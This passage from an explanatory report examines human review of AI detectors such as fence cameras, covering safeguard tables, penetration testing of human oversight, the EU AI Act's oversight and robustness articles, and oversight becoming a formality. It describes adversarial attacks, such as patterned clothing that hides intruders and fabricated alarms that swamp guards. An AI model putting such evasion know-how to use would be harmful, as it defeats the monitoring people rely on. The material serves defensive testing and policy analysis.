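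| Review screen | A true picture and a complete list of alarms | Between the detector's computer and the guard's display | Video that reaches the screen without passing through the detector; an alarm list that the detector can add to but not delete from; regular test alarms |
| Reviewer's account | The right to accept or dismiss alarms | Between a guard's rights and a supervisor's | A personal login with a second factor; automatic locking; a log that guards can't edit; two people to change the alarm threshold |
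| Decision channel | The latest decision on each alarm | Between the control room and the patrol | One shared record of each alarm's status; confirmation of receipt; a radio as backup |

The test alarms matter because an empty list looks the same on a quiet night as when the connection to the detector has failed. If the system sends a test alarm every hour and the guard's software warns the guard when one is missing, a broken connection can go unnoticed for an hour at most.

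Giving guards and supervisors different rights limits the damage a thief can do with a stolen password. A thief with a guard's login could dismiss an alarm, which would appear in the log, but couldn't silence every later alarm by raising the threshold. Requiring two people for a threshold change adds little work because such changes are rare. Requiring them for every dismissal would add much more at a site where nearly all alarms are false, so a second guard might check only a sample of dismissals, or only those of high-scoring alarms.

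Unlike the abstract model, where users log in, the fence camera takes input from anyone who walks into view. Every safeguard in the table could work as intended while a patterned jumper hides an intruder from the detector. Stopping that attack requires a measure that doesn't depend on the detector's alarm, such as a second camera or review of a random sample of unflagged frames.

The other difference is that the reviewer's interventions go back to the AI system in the diagram by Ditz and colleagues, while the guard's decision has to reach a third party, the patrol. The diagram has no arrow for that step, which failed at Kenwood High School, where the reviewers' cancellation didn't stop the police response. Anyone who uses the model for an alarm system should add the responders and draw every route by which an alarm can reach them, including a forwarded screenshot.

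### Testing review as a security control

A diagram can show where human review belongs in a system, but not whether reviewers would notice an attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on penetration testing defined a successful attack as one that defeats the system's purpose, argue that organisations should test human review as a security control instead of assuming that it works. They expect review to be stronger when reviewers have independent evidence, know where the information came from, and have the time and authority to disagree with the machine.

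In their method, testers first state the system's purpose precisely enough to test. For the fence, the purpose might be that the patrol hears within two minutes about anyone who crosses. The testers then decide what the attacker can do, run the scenario without the attack as a baseline, and repeat it several times with the attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want testers to establish what the AI can do without human approval, including what it can suppress. Under alarm review, it suppresses every image it doesn't flag.

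The main result for the fence would be the share of staged intrusions that the patrol hears about in time. To find out why the others failed, testers would also need to measure:

- how often the attack beats the detector (h)
- how often guards notice an intruder the detector has missed (c), compared with guards working without a detector
- how often guards accept a false alarm or dismiss a true one
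- how often a decision reaches the patrol late, wrongly or not at all

Testing c takes many trials. If guards catch all 30 staged intruders, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, or 100 days at one staged intrusion per eight-hour shift. Running the trials faster would make intruders unrealistically common, so the guards would probably do better than in their normal work. Threat image projection avoids some of this work, but testing the whole chain requires a person at the fence and a patrol that has been told not to arrive with guns drawn.

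Allahbakhsh and colleagues' categories help interpret the results. If a jumper usually beats the detector but the guards always catch its wearer, the system has a "behavioral susceptibility", because the attack changes the detector's output without defeating the system's purpose. If the jumper gets its wearer through only when guards have a long queue of alarms, this is a "conditional penetration", and the remedy may be more staff. Even if every attack in a test fails, attacks that the testers didn't try might still work. The detector also needs retesting after an update or a threshold change.

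The argument is sound, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no experiment to support it. Their worked example is a text-based security assistant, and they list how to measure manipulated attention and trust as an open research problem.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify if Annex III lists its use, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I. Software that marks tumours could qualify through the rules on medical devices. Whether a fence camera or a gun detector qualifies depends on its exact purpose.

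Under Article 14, as published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
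- stop the system safely

Awareness of automation bias does not ensure that reviewers catch a detector's mistakes. The airport screeners who saw misplaced frames missed knives even when they knew the alarm was wrong. A provider could meet the Act's wording with a paragraph in the manual, but showing reviewers unflagged images, or recording their opinion before they see the detector's output, would give them a chance to act on what they know.

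In a system under alarm review, a guard facing hundreds of fabricated boxes would reasonably want to use the stop button to switch the detector off. But if nobody then watches the video, the attacker gets the same result as from a perfect hiding attack. A safe stop for the fence camera therefore has to put the live video on the guard's screen and bring in enough people to watch it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

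As a hypothetical example, suppose that each reviewer independently confirms 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. Two reviewers would both confirm 9% of the false matches, but only 81% of the true ones. The rule therefore protects people against fabricated matches, but it also means missing more suspects. It does not help when the system fails to match a face, because reviewers then have no match to verify.

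According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks specific to AI. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article sets no minimum success rate against attacks and prescribes no test, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

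Neither article explicitly requires a test in which people review the output of an attacked detector. A provider could therefore test the detector against patches, give reviewers an override button and never find out whether they would use it during an attack. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with the requirement for effective oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the law. Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular decision because often nobody knows what the reviewer should have decided. A staged attack avoids this problem because the testers know whether there was an intruder.

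### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The first were due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late, and the EU postponed the duties in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Articles 14 and 15 unchanged and set new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III)
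- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk as products or parts of products (Annex I)

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit before that date can keep selling unchanged copies. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could keep using an old detector much longer, and a provider might hesitate to harden it against adversarial patches if doing so would count as a significant change and trigger all the Act's other duties.

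The amendments also add to the AI Act a rule already in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that satisfies that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. It must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. The rule avoids duplicate paperwork, but a buyer should check that someone has considered adversarial examples as well as passwords and software updates. For Annex I products, the Commission can also limit specific duties, including oversight, where other EU product law gives at least equivalent protection.

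The Act's training requirement has also changed. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### When oversight becomes a formality

A legal duty to have a reviewer may produce a person who just clicks "accept". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations often use human oversight more as a symbolic gesture than as a working safeguard. The cases it discusses range from welfare payments and medical software to aircraft and self-driving cars, and those described here involve no attacker.

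In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without a proper review because their targets were based on volume. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Of the four conditions that Ditz and colleagues and the EDPS use, Robodebt's staff lacked fitting intentions and the Polish advisers lacked causal power. Telling either group about automation bias would have helped little, because the pressure came from management.

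The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. Screeners reviewing the output of an attacked detector face a different problem, but they are under similar pressure if their employer cares mainly about short queues.

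A reviewer in name only can make a system less secure. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect to test a system because they expect people to catch its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack beats a hardened detector 50% of the time and an unhardened one 80% of the time. If a company skips the hardening because a guard will look at every image, and the hurried guard catches only 30% of what the detector misses, the attack succeeds 56% of the time, which is worse than using the hardened detector with no guard. The guard may also get the blame when something goes wrong.

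To test whether oversight works, the EDPS recommends external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time and whether their employer encourages them to disagree with the system. An audit of a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. As with agreement rates in a control room, that figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were using good judgement or rubber-stamping.

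It also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately is safer against a misleading box or heat map, because the second reviewer doesn't also see that a colleague accepted it. Both reviewers can still be misled if they look at the same altered picture.

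Other proposals include using simulated anomalies to keep reviewers alert, and "institutionalised distrust", a set of principles by the legal scholar Johann Laux. These principles would require organisations to justify using the system, rotate people in supervisory roles, involve several people in decisions, accept legal challenges and publish the results of tests of their oversight. Publishing test results would be the hardest requirement to meet with paperwork alone, although organisations would have to leave out details that help an attacker find the shift with the weakest reviewing.

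The EDPS gives little evidence that these measures reduce errors, and it is more confident about threat image projection than the airport studies justify. But the objection is strongest against a law that only requires a person to be present, and Article 14 requires more. Its requirement that reviewers be able to override the system might have given the Polish advisers a rule to cite when a manager told them not to override it.

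The EDPS suggests that organisations treat a system as though it made decisions by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. For a control room, that would mean choosing and hardening the detector as if c were zero, and relying on the guard only to the extent that tests have shown the guard catches what the detector misses.
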